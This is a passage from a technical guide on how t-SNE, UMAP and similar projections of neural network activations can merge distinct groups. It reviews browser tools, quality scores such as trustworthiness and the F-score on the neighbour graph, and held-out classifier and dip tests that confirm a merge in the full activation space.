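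An activation atlas labels each cell with the output class that its activations support most on average. In early layers, these labels can be almost arbitrary, because the activations there have little consistent effect on the output. Averaging can also cancel out opposite effects. If half of a cell's activations support "seashore" as strongly as the other half oppose it, their average effect on that class is zero.

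### What two embedding browsers let users check

*Embedding Projector* (Smilkov, Reif and colleagues, 2016) describes a browser-based tool that is part of Google's TensorFlow software. Clicking on a point lists its nearest neighbours and their distances. In the version TensorFlow hosts online, the list is headed "Nearest points in the original space", so users can compare it with the points that appear nearby on screen. Google warns on a course page that missing neighbours can make the view misleading.

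The neighbour list can itself be wrong. *Embedding Projector: fix knn for non-normalized vectors*, a correction proposed on GitHub, explains that the search by cosine distance was written for vectors of length 1 but received vectors of any length. Without normalisation, a very long vector can appear close to many others. It is safer to rescale the vectors before loading them, or to calculate the neighbours of a few points separately.

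Three other operations can help expose a merge:

- **Other components.** The tool computes the first ten principal components and can plot any two or three of them. In Lampinen and colleagues' networks with one easy question, switching to the third component would have revealed the hard feature.
- **Isolating a group.** Users can select a suspicious cluster and run PCA or t-SNE on those points alone, so differences between other groups no longer affect the result. The online version may use only a sample of the data for t-SNE and UMAP, which can leave out most of a rare group.
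- **A custom axis.** The user enters two search terms, and the tool projects the data onto the line between the averages of the two sets of matching points.

*Activation Space Viewer*, a small web page, illustrates how much a custom axis can change a plot. It shows activations from the language model Qwen3-32B for 350 scenarios, each with two answers based on different theories of decision-making. According to its notes, the two kinds of answer may be nearly indistinguishable in the PCA view. A second view uses the difference between their averages as the horizontal axis. An AI system wrote the page's code and commentary, so it is only an illustration.

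As with LDA, a gap along such an axis can be an artefact. For example, if you randomly split 700 points from one round Gaussian cluster in 5,120 dimensions, the size of these activations, into two groups of 350, the groups will appear about 5.4 standard deviations apart along the line between their averages. The effect is smaller in real activations, which usually vary mainly along far fewer directions. The viewer also shows a classifier's accuracy on test data, which is better evidence than the gap.

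Embedding Atlas has a nearest-neighbour search too, and users can load neighbours they calculated in the full space. It also links its plot to charts of other information about each point. For example, if a user selects a cluster and the chart of text lengths has two peaks, the cluster may contain two kinds of input. The tool doesn't offer side-by-side comparison, which would make it easier to see how groups change between projections. Ren and colleagues did not run a user study, so we don't know whether these features help people notice merges.

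### Signs of a possible merge

Each of the signs below can also have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed examples under one label | The examples share a less obvious property, or the layer doesn't distinguish them | Train a classifier to separate them in the full space and test it on new activations |
| A dumb-bell shape, with two dense ends and a thin neck | One group varies gradually and has few examples in the middle | Read examples along the neck, then remove them and project again |
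| A group that divides on a rerun or at another setting | The projection has split a single group | See whether the same points separate each time, then test that division in the full space |
| A vague automatic label | The group covers a broad topic | Read random examples from several parts of the group |
| Two adjacent points with no listed neighbours in common | A large group contains many small neighbourhoods | Compare neighbour lists across the whole group |
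| Nearly all points in one small patch | The data have one main group and a few extreme points | Zoom in, then project again without the outliers |

Rerunning a projection with too low a perplexity can split a single group. The evidence for two groups is stronger if the same points separate at several settings and from several random starts.

### How people use and read projections

Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers that used projections for visual analysis. They counted a method as misused if the task depended on structure the method doesn't preserve well, such as distances between clusters in t-SNE. t-SNE appeared in 75 papers and UMAP in 31, and these two accounted for most of the misuse. More than 40% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method.

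By this standard, looking for clusters with t-SNE or UMAP is not misuse. Jeon and colleagues cite a user study by Xia and colleagues in which people identified clusters best with these two methods. But a suitable method can still fail on a particular dataset, as t-SNE did on the space shuttle data. Almost none of the papers that Jeon and colleagues reviewed reported the methods' settings, so they judged the methods without considering settings, and readers of those papers can't check whether another setting would have shown more clusters.

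The researchers also interviewed 12 people who used projections in their work. Eight had adjusted the settings by hand to get a readable or attractive plot with well-separated groups, and four had done so without understanding what the settings did. Adjusting by hand may reduce merges between groups the researcher already knows about, but someone who stops once those groups separate could easily miss a group that has no label. We can't tell from 12 interviews how common these habits are in interpretability research, especially since the review did not focus on neural network activations. The paper recommends checking finished plots with overlays that mark badly projected points.

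The thesis chapter *Perception and Misperception of Clustering in Nonlinear Dimension Reduction* tested how people read such plots. In the study, 127 people recruited online saw artificial four-dimensional data with three clusters of different shapes and sizes. Each trial paired a two-dimensional plot with a tour, an animation that moves through many linear projections, and participants decided whether both showed the same data. The analysis used the 15 trials per person in which the data were the same, giving 1,905 answers divided equally among t-SNE, UMAP and three similar methods.

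When clusters in the data were farther apart, people answered more accurately with UMAP plots but less accurately with t-SNE plots. From the least to the most separated data, the odds of a correct answer rose about threefold for UMAP (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 8.2) and fell to about one-fourteenth for t-SNE (a reduction of between 4 and 46 times). The other three methods showed no clear trend. In one example, t-SNE understated the gaps between three well-separated clusters and split one of them, so the plot seemed to show four. UMAP did worse on another dataset with little separation, where two-thirds of the answers were correct for t-SNE and none were for UMAP, although each plot had only three to six answers.

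The study didn't measure merging directly. Participants might have thought the displays showed different data because of a merge, a split or a distorted shape. Four-dimensional data are also far simpler than network activations, and a tour of thousands of dimensions would be much harder to follow. Still, the results show that people can misread a plot even when the clusters are far apart in the original data.

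No one can rule out a merge from the plot alone. If half of a group's activations were moved far away along a direction that a linear projection discards, the full space would contain two groups, but the same projection would still plot each point where it was before.

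## Measuring which groups a projection has wrongly joined

Many scores compare a plot with the activations it was made from, but only some detect merges. Others detect splits or badly placed groups, and a plot can score well on those while two of its groups lie on top of each other.

### Trustworthiness and continuity

Trustworthiness penalises false neighbours, and continuity penalises missing ones. To compute trustworthiness, we take each point's *k* nearest neighbours on the plot and pick out those that aren't among its *k* nearest in the full space. If *j* is a false neighbour of *i*, it adds a penalty of *r*ᵢⱼ − *k*, where *r*ᵢⱼ is its rank in the full space (1 for the nearest point to *i*, 2 for the next, and so on). *Novel Online Dimensionality Reduction Method* gives the standard formula for *n* points:

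*T*(*k*) = 1 − 2/(*nk*(2*n* − 3*k* − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (*r*ᵢⱼ − *k*)

Continuity swaps the two spaces, adding up the penalties for missing neighbours using their ranks on the plot. The fraction in both scores is the total penalty divided by its largest possible value, which occurs when every point's neighbours in one space are the points furthest from it in the other. Scores range from 0 for the worst possible projection to 1 for a perfect one.

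This scaling makes small merges almost invisible. Suppose we plot 10,000 activations that include two clusters of 50. The clusters are separate in the full space but adjacent, so each point's nearest neighbours are the 49 others in its own cluster, followed by the 50 in the other one. The projection mixes these two clusters completely and leaves everything else intact. With *k* = 15, the effect on trustworthiness is as follows:

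1. Each point's 15 plotted neighbours are a random draw from the 99 other points in the mixture. On average, 15 × 50/99 ≈ 7.58 of them come from the other cluster.
2. The other cluster's points have ranks 50 to 99 in the full space, or 74.5 on average, so each adds a penalty of about 74.5 − 15 = 59.5.
3. The total is 7.58 × 59.5 ≈ 451 per point, or about 45,100 for all 100 points.
4. The largest possible total is 10,000 × 15 × 19,954/2, or about 1.5 billion. Trustworthiness therefore falls by 45,100 divided by 1.5 billion, which is 0.00003.

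A score of 0.95 would become 0.94997. If the mixing also scrambles the order within each cluster, the score and continuity both fall by about 0.000036.

Merging adjacent clusters lowers trustworthiness the least, and these clusters are hard to keep apart. If the same two clusters lay at opposite ends of the data, mixing them would lower trustworthiness by about 0.005. For a complete merge of two adjacent clusters to lower it by 0.01, the clusters would need about 820 points each, which together make up 16% of the data.

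Trustworthiness can also miss the opposite error, in which a projection splits a single group. Ros and colleagues scattered 2,000 points at random over a flat sheet in three dimensions. PCA reproduced the sheet perfectly, while t-SNE broke it into separate clumps, but the two plots had almost the same trustworthiness.

### Scores for each point and each pair of groups

Calculating trustworthiness separately for each point doesn't solve the problem. A point in the mixed clusters has a penalty of 451 out of a possible 149,655, so its score is still 0.997.

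A better measure is the share of each point's plotted neighbours that are false, with *k* close to the size of the groups we care about. With *k* = 15, scrambling the order within a cluster of 50 makes 69% of the neighbours false, and merging it with the other cluster raises this only to 85%. With *k* = 49, scrambling within the cluster produces no false neighbours, while the merge makes 51% of them false.

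If we know the groups, from labels or from clustering in the full space, we can score each pair. For groups A and B, we calculate the share of A's neighbours that belong to B, first in the plot and then in the full space. For the two clusters of 50, the share is 51% in the plot and 0% in the full space, regardless of how many other points the dataset contains. Doing this for every pair produces a table that shows which groups the projection has joined.

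Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, made a similar table for the full space. They trained a classifier on language model activations for each pair of emotions, such as joy and anger, and recorded its accuracy on test examples. If two groups mix on the plot but a classifier separates them accurately in the full space, the projection probably merged them.

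### Scores for whole groups

Many group scores measure only how well the groups separate on the plot. Kim, Telea and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Cluster Separation Using High-Dimensional Sharpened Dimensionality Reduction*, point out that high separation isn't always good. A good plot shows separate clusters where, and only where, the data have them. We can't check this with a silhouette score calculated on the plot alone.

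Jeon, Ko and colleagues proposed two measures, steadiness and cohesiveness, in 2021. According to Gunaratne, Kobourov and Miller's *Class Angular Distortion Index for Dimensionality Reduction* (2026), steadiness measures how well groups on the plot hold together in the full space, so it falls when the projection merges clusters. Cohesiveness measures how well groups in the full space stay together on the plot, so it falls when the projection splits them.

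Neither score needs labels, because the method finds the groups itself. This is useful for exploring unlabelled activations, but the current implementation can't test a pair of groups the researcher chooses. It is also slow. In tests by Ros and colleagues on a laptop, it took 46 seconds to compute both scores for 5,000 points and ran out of memory at 19,000. Computing trustworthiness for the larger dataset took 22 seconds.

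*Classes Are Not Clusters*, by Jeon, Kuo and colleagues, introduced two measures called label-trustworthiness and label-continuity. Both compare how separate each pair of known labels is on the plot with how separate it is in the full space, so they allow for labels that were never separate to begin with. Label-trustworthiness falls if the plot shows less separation, which indicates a merge. Label-continuity falls if the plot shows more, which indicates an exaggerated gap.

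Suppose we measure separation on a scale from 0 to 1. If deer and trucks score 0.9 in the full space and 0.2 on the plot, the loss of 0.7 lowers label-trustworthiness. If crabs and lobsters score 0.2 in both, they don't lower it, because the projection kept their separation the same. A silhouette score on the plot would penalise both pairs.

Averaging can hide merges here too. Twenty labels form 190 pairs, so a complete merge of one pair lowers the average by at most about 0.005. The values for individual pairs are more informative.

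According to Gunaratne and colleagues, these two scores also rely on the centres of the groups, which is a problem when groups surround one another. In a test with five hollow spheres, one inside another, all the centres nearly coincided, so the scores counted the spheres as overlapping. They were best for a plot that placed the points at random.

### Precision and recall on the neighbour graph

All the scores so far judge the finished plot. van der Hoorn and colleagues instead score the neighbour graph of t-SNE or UMAP.

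Precision is the share of a point's link weight that goes to points with the same label:

precision = weight of links to the same label / weight of all links

A precision of 0.6 means that 40% of the point's attraction is towards other groups, so low precision warns of a merge.

Recall measures whether the graph holds each group together, so low recall warns of a split:

recall = *L*/(*L* + *αM* + (1 − *α*)*U*)

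For a given point, *L* is the number of same-label points it is directly linked to, and *M* is the number it isn't. *U* is the number it can't reach even through a chain of points with the same label. The user sets *α* between 0 and 1. At *α* = 1, recall is perfect only if every pair of points in the group is directly linked, while at *α* = 0 it is enough for a chain to connect each pair.

For example, suppose a point has four companions with the same label. It is linked to two of them, and the other two are linked only to each other. Its recall is 2/4 at both *α* = 0 and *α* = 1. If we link the point to one of the other two, it can reach all four companions, so its recall rises to 1 at *α* = 0. At *α* = 1 its recall rises only to 3/4, because it has direct links to only three of them.

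van der Hoorn and colleagues tested these scores on three well-separated clusters of 50 points each. As they raised the t-SNE perplexity, the graph first held each cluster together and then began to join different clusters:

| Perplexity | Precision | Recall, *α* = 0 | Recall, *α* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | very low | very low |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | below 0.68 |
| 37 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.68 |
| 68 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
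| 80 | 0.92 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 149 | 0.37 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

At a perplexity of 2, the plot broke each cluster into many small pieces. At 68, it showed three clear clusters. At 80, the graph had begun to link the two closest clusters, mainly through the points on their facing edges. If every pair had the same weight, precision would be 49/149, or 0.33, so at 149 the graph contained almost no trace of the clusters.

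Precision stays perfect up to a perplexity of 68, even though each cluster has only 50 points, because the researchers discard the weakest links. t-SNE gives every pair some weight, so they keep only the strongest links, which make up 90% of the total. If all distances within a cluster are equal, and so are the distances to the nearest other cluster, a perplexity of 68 puts about 10% of each point's weight on that other cluster, which is the share the researchers discard. Perfect precision therefore shows only that any links between two groups are weak, not that there are none.

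### Telling a graph fault from a placement fault

Comparing the scores with the finished plot shows where an error arose:

| Graph | Plot | Likely source of the error |
|---|---|---|
| High precision for both groups | The groups mix | Placement |
| Low precision for both groups | The groups mix | Graph settings, or the activations themselves |
| High recall for one group | The group is in pieces | Placement |
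| Low recall for one group | The group is in pieces | Too few neighbours, or a group that really has several parts |

van der Hoorn and colleagues demonstrate this with 19,029 nerve fibres from brain scans, each described by 40 numbers and labelled as one of eight bundles. In one UMAP plot, a second bundle seemed to cut the first in two. However, the first bundle had very high recall at *α* = 0, meaning that chains of links connected all its fibres. Another run with the same settings showed it in one piece, so the split came from the placement.

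Some fibres in the first bundle also had lower precision because they had links to the second. The plot therefore correctly showed the two bundles close together, although it wrongly split one of them. The silhouette score was higher for the better plot, but it couldn't show whether the graph or the placement had caused the problem. We could diagnose a merge in the same way as this split, by looking for groups that mix on the plot despite high precision.

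Low precision is harder to interpret. The researchers also examined 735 records of human movement, each with 561 numbers and one of six activity labels. One activity received 97% of its link weight from its own records. The other five formed a set of three and a set of two, with many links inside each set. The activities in each set also mixed on the UMAP plot.

The researchers then clustered the full data into three groups with a Gaussian mixture. Using these groups as labels considerably improved precision. This is only weak evidence that three is the right number, because combining two labels turns any links between them into links within one group, which can never lower precision. Recall fell, as we'd expect with larger groups.

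Low precision in the graph also doesn't prove that the activations lack a distinction between two groups. The graph depends on distances, so if the groups differ only in a direction of low variance, other directions can determine which points are close together. A classifier trained on the full activations might still separate the groups.

### Choosing perplexity by F-score

A very small neighbourhood gives high precision and low recall, while a very large one does the opposite. The F-score combines the two:

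*F* = (*β*² + 1) × precision × recall / (*β*² × precision + recall)

With *β* = 1, precision and recall count equally. Van der Hoorn and colleagues average this score within each label and then across labels, so a group of 50 counts as much as a group of 5,000. A search algorithm then looks for the perplexity with the highest score, which requires building the graph for each candidate but not the plot.

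The result depends on how cohesive the user wants each group to be. In the three-cluster example, every perplexity in the table from 5 to 68 gives a perfect score at *α* = 0, but only 68 does at *α* = 1.

The default perplexity of 30 split each nerve fibre bundle into several pieces. The researchers searched perplexities between 2 and 1,000 with *α* = 0 and found that 606 was best, with an overall score of 0.95. One bundle still had low recall, so they searched again for that bundle alone, up to 5,000. The best perplexity for it was 1,331 at *α* = 0 and 4,609 at *α* = 0.5.

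Those larger values fixed the split in one bundle and made it denser, but three other bundles lost their clear separation and moved closer to it and to one another, bringing them nearer to a merge. When groups differ this much, it's safer to check the F-score for each label and compare plots at several perplexities than to rely on a single best value.

The F-score evaluates only the labelled groups. If a label covers two distinct groups, merging them raises the label's recall, so the search can favour a perplexity that joins them. Van der Hoorn and colleagues also advise against adjusting the graph until it matches groups found by a clustering algorithm, because this can impose a structure that the data do not have.

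### The leave-one-out map

PCA has a formula that places any new activation on the plot, but t-SNE only positions the activations it was run on. In *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, Liu, Ma and Zhong (2025) add a new activation by fixing every plotted point and finding the position for the new one that gives the lowest t-SNE loss. Repeating this for different activations produces what they call the leave-one-out map.

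A small change in a data point can make its plotted position jump from one cluster to another. One experiment used 500 points from two overlapping Gaussian clusters and moved an extra point steadily from one centre to the other. Between 47% and 48% of the way, its plotted position jumped to the other cluster. The plot therefore showed a clean gap where the data had a gradual transition.

The researchers use the map to give each plotted point two scores, neither of which needs labels:

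- **Perturbation score.** This is how far the plotted point moves if we change its activation by a moderate amount along the main directions of variance. A high score means that the point could easily have landed somewhere else. It detects misplaced points and exaggerated gaps.
- **Singularity score.** This measures how strongly the plotted point reacts to an extremely small change. It is the inverse of the smallest curvature of the loss around the point's position, so it is high where the loss is nearly flat in some direction. High scores scattered across the plot suggest that t-SNE has split real groups into small false ones.

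The perturbation score can also help detect one kind of merge, in which a cluster absorbs points that don't belong to it. Liu and colleagues used t-SNE to plot the activations of a ResNet-18 network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They plotted its activations for test images and for photographs of textures, a kind of image absent from its training data. t-SNE placed some of the textures inside the clusters for deer, trucks and cars.

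Within those three clusters, a randomly chosen texture had a higher perturbation score than a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 image about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An outlier detector based on kernel PCA reached 70%. The score is useful for deciding which images to inspect first, but it can't reliably separate textures from CIFAR-10 images by itself.

The score would probably miss a complete merge of two clusters. If the points of both clusters share one stable region of the plot, changing an activation slightly only moves its point within that region, so the score stays low.

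The method also assumes that adding or removing one activation hardly changes the rest of the plot. In Liu and colleagues' tests, removing a point typically changed the layout by 3% to 7%. But Bergam and colleagues' poison point joined two clusters by itself, so the assumption can fail when a merge depends on a single activation.

Exact perturbation scores took 35 seconds per point to compute on a laptop, so 5,000 points would take two days. Approximations reduced the total to about 40 minutes. Singularity scores for the same 5,000 points took 16 seconds.

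Singularity scores can also guide the choice of perplexity. The researchers average the highest 5% of scores at each perplexity. As perplexity rises, this average falls quickly, then levels off. They recommend a perplexity near the bend in this curve, where most false splits have disappeared. The rule doesn't test for merges, and they warn that a much higher perplexity may merge clusters.

### Angles, gaps and local stretching

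Three scores from 2026 measure the geometry of the plot. They are better at detecting distorted or badly placed groups than at finding merges.

The Class Angular Distortion Index of Gunaratne and colleagues measures how each group looks from the others. It takes a point in one group and two points in another, then compares the angle between the two, as seen from the first, before and after the projection:

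index = average of (cos *θ*_full − cos *θ*_plot)²

An index of 0 means the projection preserved every angle. If a projection squashes a ring into a blob, the angles change and the index rises. It also rises if the plot misplaces one group relative to another. We can calculate the index for each pair of groups to see which pairs are distorted.

A merge changes the angles too, but the index detects merges poorly, partly because large groups contribute far more sets of three points than small ones. If 10,000 points formed 200 groups of 50, the recommended sample of 400,000 sets would include only about 20 from any given pair of groups.

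The index also penalises plots for showing real gaps between clusters in high dimensions. For the two round clusters in 512 dimensions, the three distances in each set are nearly equal, so the angle in the full space is about 59°. A plot with a wide gap between the clusters reduces this angle to nearly 0° and scores about 0.23, even though the clusters are distinct.

Ros and colleagues' Gap Index measures the empty areas of a plot. It joins the plotted points into triangles that cover the plot without overlapping, then compares each triangle with the one formed by the same three activations in the full space. If a triangle takes up a share *p* of the total area on the plot and a share *f* in the full space, its distortion is

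*D* = (*p* − *f*)/max(*p*, *f*)

The value is positive where the plot has stretched the space and negative where it has compressed it. The overall index is a weighted average of the absolute distortions, so 0 is best. In a t-SNE plot of five clusters, colouring the triangles showed that two of the clusters were too close together and the other three too far apart.

Strong compression between two groups may be an early sign of a merge. For activations with thousands of dimensions, however, Ros and colleagues warn that all the triangles in the full space can have similar areas. The index then mostly reflects how densely the points are packed on the plot, so every tight group looks compressed whether or not it contains a merge. The index's main advantage is speed, as it took under 10 seconds for 250,000 points.

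*FADEx* (Meneses, Ortigossa et al., 2026) measures local stretching. For each point, it fits a linear map from the point's neighbours in the full space to their positions on the plot. The map's largest singular value is the greatest factor by which it stretches any direction, so a value above 1 means the neighbourhood has expanded and a value below 1 means it has shrunk. Across seven datasets, the correlation between this measure and a simple ratio of distances ranged from 0.37 to 0.92.

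FADEx can flag a neighbourhood that t-SNE has split, but its fit at each point uses only that point's neighbours in the full space. If a projection places one well-separated group on top of another without changing the shape of either, every fit stays the same, so FADEx does not detect the merge.

### When scores disagree

Gunaratne and colleagues compared eight group scores on projections of 19 datasets. The combined steadiness and cohesiveness score had a rank correlation of only 0.35 with the silhouette score and 0.39 with the combined label-trustworthiness and label-continuity score. A correlation of 1 would mean that two scores always ranked the plots in the same order. Every score except Gunaratne and colleagues' own index rated a random arrangement of points above a clearly more informative plot at least once.

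Their index may have had an advantage in this comparison because they designed the five artificial datasets to include shapes that other scores handle badly. They also included a projection trained with the labels to minimise the index, so that projection's good results on the index were expected.

Different scores can also lead to very different settings. Liu and colleagues used several to choose a t-SNE perplexity for two sets of mouse cell measurements. One, from *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings*, shuffles each gene's values across the cells, repeats the projection, and looks for points whose neighbourhoods are no better preserved than in the shuffled version. DynamicViz repeats the projection on resampled data to measure its stability, and EMBEDR tests whether each neighbourhood is better preserved than expected by chance.

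| Method | Perplexity for embryo cells | Perplexity for brain cells |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity score | 25 | 95 |
| scDEED, bend in the curve | 3 | 10 |
| scDEED, fewest dubious points | no single value | 145 |
| DynamicViz | 20 | 10 |
| EMBEDR | failed to run | 145 |

For the brain cells, a perplexity of 10 produced many false splits. Perplexities of 95 and 145 both avoided them and preserved neighbourhoods about equally well, so we can't use these scores to choose between them.

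An analyst who tries many settings can therefore usually find a score that favours the plot they prefer. Tuning to a single score can also encourage merges. When Gunaratne and colleagues varied UMAP's settings on the five nested spheres, their index was best at settings where some neighbouring spheres had partly merged. They argue that this reflects how close the spheres really are. That is reasonable for studying how groups relate, but a researcher who wanted to count the groups would get the wrong answer.

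A plot can also get much worse with little change in most of its scores. Ros and colleagues took a plot of 5,000 points from a 200-dimensional ball and gradually moved the points towards or away from 50 anchor points, which created false clumps and gaps. The Gap Index rose from 0.444 to 0.745, but trustworthiness, continuity, steadiness and most of the other scores hardly changed.

These experiments show that a good score is weak evidence when the settings were chosen to get the best score, though none shows analysts deliberately gaming one. It is safer to choose the settings with one score and check the result with another, preferably on a fresh sample of activations. For merges, the check should include a table of group pairs, because a merge between two small groups can have little effect on any overall average.

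### Choosing a measure

| Question | Measure | Required inputs | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are neighbours on the plot also neighbours in the full space? | Trustworthiness | Activations, plot, *k* | Merges of small, adjacent clusters |
| Are neighbours in the full space still close on the plot? | Continuity | Activations, plot, *k* | Merges of small, adjacent clusters |
| Which two groups have mixed? | Share of neighbours from the other group, in both spaces | Activations, plot, *k*, labels or full-space clusters | Groups that the labels leave out |
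| Do groups on the plot hold together in the full space? | Steadiness | Activations, plot | Can't test a chosen pair of groups |
| Do groups in the full space stay whole on the plot? | Cohesiveness | Activations, plot | Can't test a chosen group |
| Has the plot reduced the separation between labels? | Label-trustworthiness | Activations, plot, labels | Nested groups with the same centre |
| Has the plot exaggerated the separation between labels? | Label-continuity | Activations, plot, labels | Nested groups with the same centre |
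| Does the neighbour graph join different groups? | Precision | Neighbour graph, labels | Merges that arise during placement |
| Does the neighbour graph hold each group together? | Recall | Neighbour graph, labels | Links between different groups |
| Which points could easily have landed elsewhere? | Perturbation score | Activations, plot, the method's loss function | Two groups that share one stable region |
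| Has a low perplexity created false splits? | Singularity score | Activations, plot, the method's loss function | Merges |
| Has the plot preserved the shape and arrangement of groups? | Class Angular Distortion Index | Activations, plot, labels | Small groups; can favour partial merges |
| Which empty areas has the plot stretched or compressed? | Gap Index | Plot, distances in the full space | Mostly reflects point density in very high dimensions |
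| Where has the plot stretched or shrunk neighbourhoods? | FADEx | Activations, plot | Groups laid on top of each other |

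## Confirming and correcting a merge in the full activation space

The measures in the previous section can identify a cluster that may contain two groups. To confirm the merge, we have to show that the groups separate in the full space, using activations that we didn't use to find the separation. How we do this depends on whether we have labels for the suspected groups.

### Testing a suspected merge with labels

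Suppose a plot of a language model's activations shows one cluster that contains both recipes and chemistry instructions. We have 60 texts of each kind and ten activations from each text, which makes 1,200 activations of 4,096 numbers. The test has four steps:

1. Set aside ten recipes and ten chemistry texts. Their 200 activations are the held-out set, and the other 1,000 are for training.
2. Train a classifier to separate the two kinds of text using the full training activations.
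3. Train the same type of classifier on the two-dimensional positions of those activations.
4. Apply both classifiers to the held-out activations and compare their confusion matrices, which count how many members of each group get each label.

In this invented example, the results are as follows:

| True group | Full space: recipe | Full space: chemistry | Projection: recipe | Projection: chemistry |
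|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 97 | 3 | 58 | 42 |
| Chemistry | 5 | 95 | 50 | 50 |

The classifier is right for 192 of the 200 activations in the full space (96%) and for 108 in the projection (54%). Guessing would give 50% on average, with a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5/200) = 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. The full-space result is 13 standard errors above chance. The projected result is only 1.1 above it, and a classifier that guessed would do at least that well about one time in seven. So the layer encodes the distinction, and we have no good evidence that any of it survives in the plot.

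The plot could still retain a small part of the separation between the groups, because with 200 activations the 95% confidence interval for the projected accuracy runs from about 47% to 61%. If the groups are Gaussian with the same shape, 96% accuracy implies a separation *D* of at least 3.5 in the full space, and 61% would correspond to less than 0.6 in the plot.

With more than two groups, we should compare the matrices one pair of groups at a time, because overall accuracy can hide a merge, like the averaged scores in the previous section. Completely merging two of 20 equally sized groups lowers overall accuracy only from 100% to 95%.

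t-SNE and UMAP often produce curved groups, so a linear classifier can fail to separate groups that are clearly apart on the plot. It's safer to run the comparison with a linear classifier and again with nearest neighbours before concluding that the projection lost the distinction.

t-SNE has no formula for placing new activations, so we have to project all 1,200 together and then use the same division into training and held-out points. This is acceptable because t-SNE never uses the labels. A supervised projection such as LDA does use them, so we must fit it to the training activations alone.

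### Which stage caused the merge

The two accuracies, together with the labels and the picture, usually identify the stage at fault:

| Full space | Projection | What the analysis shows | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 54% | One cluster | The projection |
| 96% | 75% | Two overlapping groups | The projection lost part of the distinction |
| 96% | 95% | One label for both groups | The classifier or clustering algorithm |
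| 96% | 95% | Two labels but one visible patch | The display |
| 52% | 53% | One cluster | None found, as the layer may not encode the distinction |
| 52% | 95% | Two clusters | The test itself |

If the classifier performs at chance in both spaces, the network may still encode the distinction at that layer. The training set may be too small, or the classifier may be too simple to capture the distinction. More training data and a nonlinear classifier are worth trying before concluding that the distinction is absent.

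The last row is suspicious because a projection can't add information. Either the full-space classifier fitted noise in the 4,096 dimensions and needs stronger regularisation (a penalty on large weights), or the projection used the held-out labels.

### Why training accuracy proves nothing

In the full space, the recipe classifier could have reached 100% accuracy on its training activations whatever the labels were. As in the earlier coin-toss example, it has more weights than training activations, so a solution always exists as long as no activation lies in the flat space through the others.

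Recording more activations than dimensions doesn't by itself solve this. Thomas Cover proved in the 1960s that, for 2(*d* + 1) points in general position in *d* dimensions, a flat boundary can produce exactly half of all possible labellings. With 4,096 dimensions, a random labelling of 8,194 activations therefore has an even chance of being perfectly separable. That chance falls towards zero only when there are clearly more than 8,194 activations.

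Unlabelled plots have the same weakness. Pires and Branco (2019) prove in *High dimensionality* that if *n* points have at least *n* − 1 dimensions, a linear projection can produce almost any two-dimensional arrangement of them, up to a change of scale and position. They demonstrate this by projecting 400 photographs of faces, each with 10,304 pixels, onto an arbitrary pattern. A projection that puts all the points on two spots is a special case.

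The effect can persist even when there are fewer dimensions than points. Pires and Branco took 62 tissue samples, invented an arrangement that kept the normal and tumour samples apart, and looked for the projection of the data closest to it. With only ten genes chosen at random from 2,000, the two groups still visibly separated. Some of that separation may be real, since the groups differ biologically, but the plot alone can't show how much.

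A held-out test avoids the problem because we fix the direction before we look at the held-out points. If the direction only fits chance patterns in the training set, the held-out groups will overlap along it.

### Related prompts on both sides of the split

The 200 held-out activations in the example come from 20 texts that were not used to train the classifier. If we had divided the 1,200 activations at random, nearly every text would have had activations in both the training and held-out sets. The classifier could have learned to recognise individual texts, for example from a rare word or a particular style, and scored well without learning any general difference between recipes and chemistry.

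The same leak occurs with prompts made from a template. "How do I boil rice?" and "How do I boil pasta?" are nearly the same input, and so are a question and its translation. All versions of a prompt should go into the same set.

A control with random labels can expose a leak between the training and held-out sets. We give every text a random label, keep that label for all its activations, and repeat the whole test several times. Held-out accuracy should average about 50%, so an average well above that indicates a leak.

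Treating related activations as independent also makes the standard error too small, because activations from the same text tend to be classified correctly or incorrectly together. In the worst case, the ten activations from each text always give the same result, and the held-out set is equivalent to only 20 independent observations. The standard error at chance is then √(0.25/20), or 11.2 points. The full-space accuracy of 96% would still be about four standard errors above chance, but an accuracy of 65% would no longer be convincing.

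### Looking for two groups without labels

Without labels, we need to find a direction that might divide the cluster and then check whether unseen activations also form two groups along it:

1. Divide the activations in the suspected cluster into two halves, keeping related inputs together.
2. Use the first half to find a splitting direction, for example by running a clustering algorithm with two clusters and applying LDA to the result.
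3. Project the second half onto this direction without adjusting it.
4. Test whether the projected values have two peaks.
5. Repeat the whole procedure on simulated data with a single cluster and compare the results.

The dip test is a common choice for the fourth step. It starts from the cumulative curve of the data, which gives the share of values at or below each point. *Feature Selection For High-Dimensional Clustering* (2014) gives the definition

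dip = min over *G* of max over *x* of |*F*(*x*) − *G*(*x*)|

where *F* is the cumulative curve of the data and *G* can be the curve of any distribution with one peak. In other words, we find the one-peaked distribution that fits best and measure the largest gap that remains. The dip is always below 0.25, and two tight groups of equal size come close to that limit.

The test decides whether a dip is large enough by comparing it with dips from a uniform distribution. *Incorporating User's Preference into Attributed Graph Clustering* (2020) explains that uniform data tend to produce larger dips than other one-peaked distributions. This makes false alarms rare for a bell-shaped cluster but also makes the test less sensitive to small differences.

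The dip test can miss a distinction that a labelled test would find easily. The combined distribution of two equal Gaussian groups has two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. At exactly two standard deviations, a classifier with labels could still be right 84% of the time. The dip test can also miss a small group, because a group with 2% of the points barely changes the cumulative curve.

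Comparing one Gaussian with a mixture of two is more sensitive. We fit both models to the second half's projected values and measure how much the mixture improves the log-likelihood. The mixture will always improve it somewhat because it has more parameters, and the standard tables for judging the improvement don't apply when the models differ in their number of components. Two Gaussians can also fit a single skewed group better than one does. If the mixture fits much better but the dip test finds only one peak, the evidence for two groups is weak.

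### Comparison with simulated clusters

Pires and Branco recommend generating artificial datasets that resemble the real one, analysing them in the same way, and comparing the results. For a suspected merge, we can draw simulated clusters from a single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the real cluster. These have the same spread in every direction but contain no subgroups. If the real cluster produces a larger dip than, say, 490 of 500 simulated ones, a single Gaussian is an unlikely explanation.

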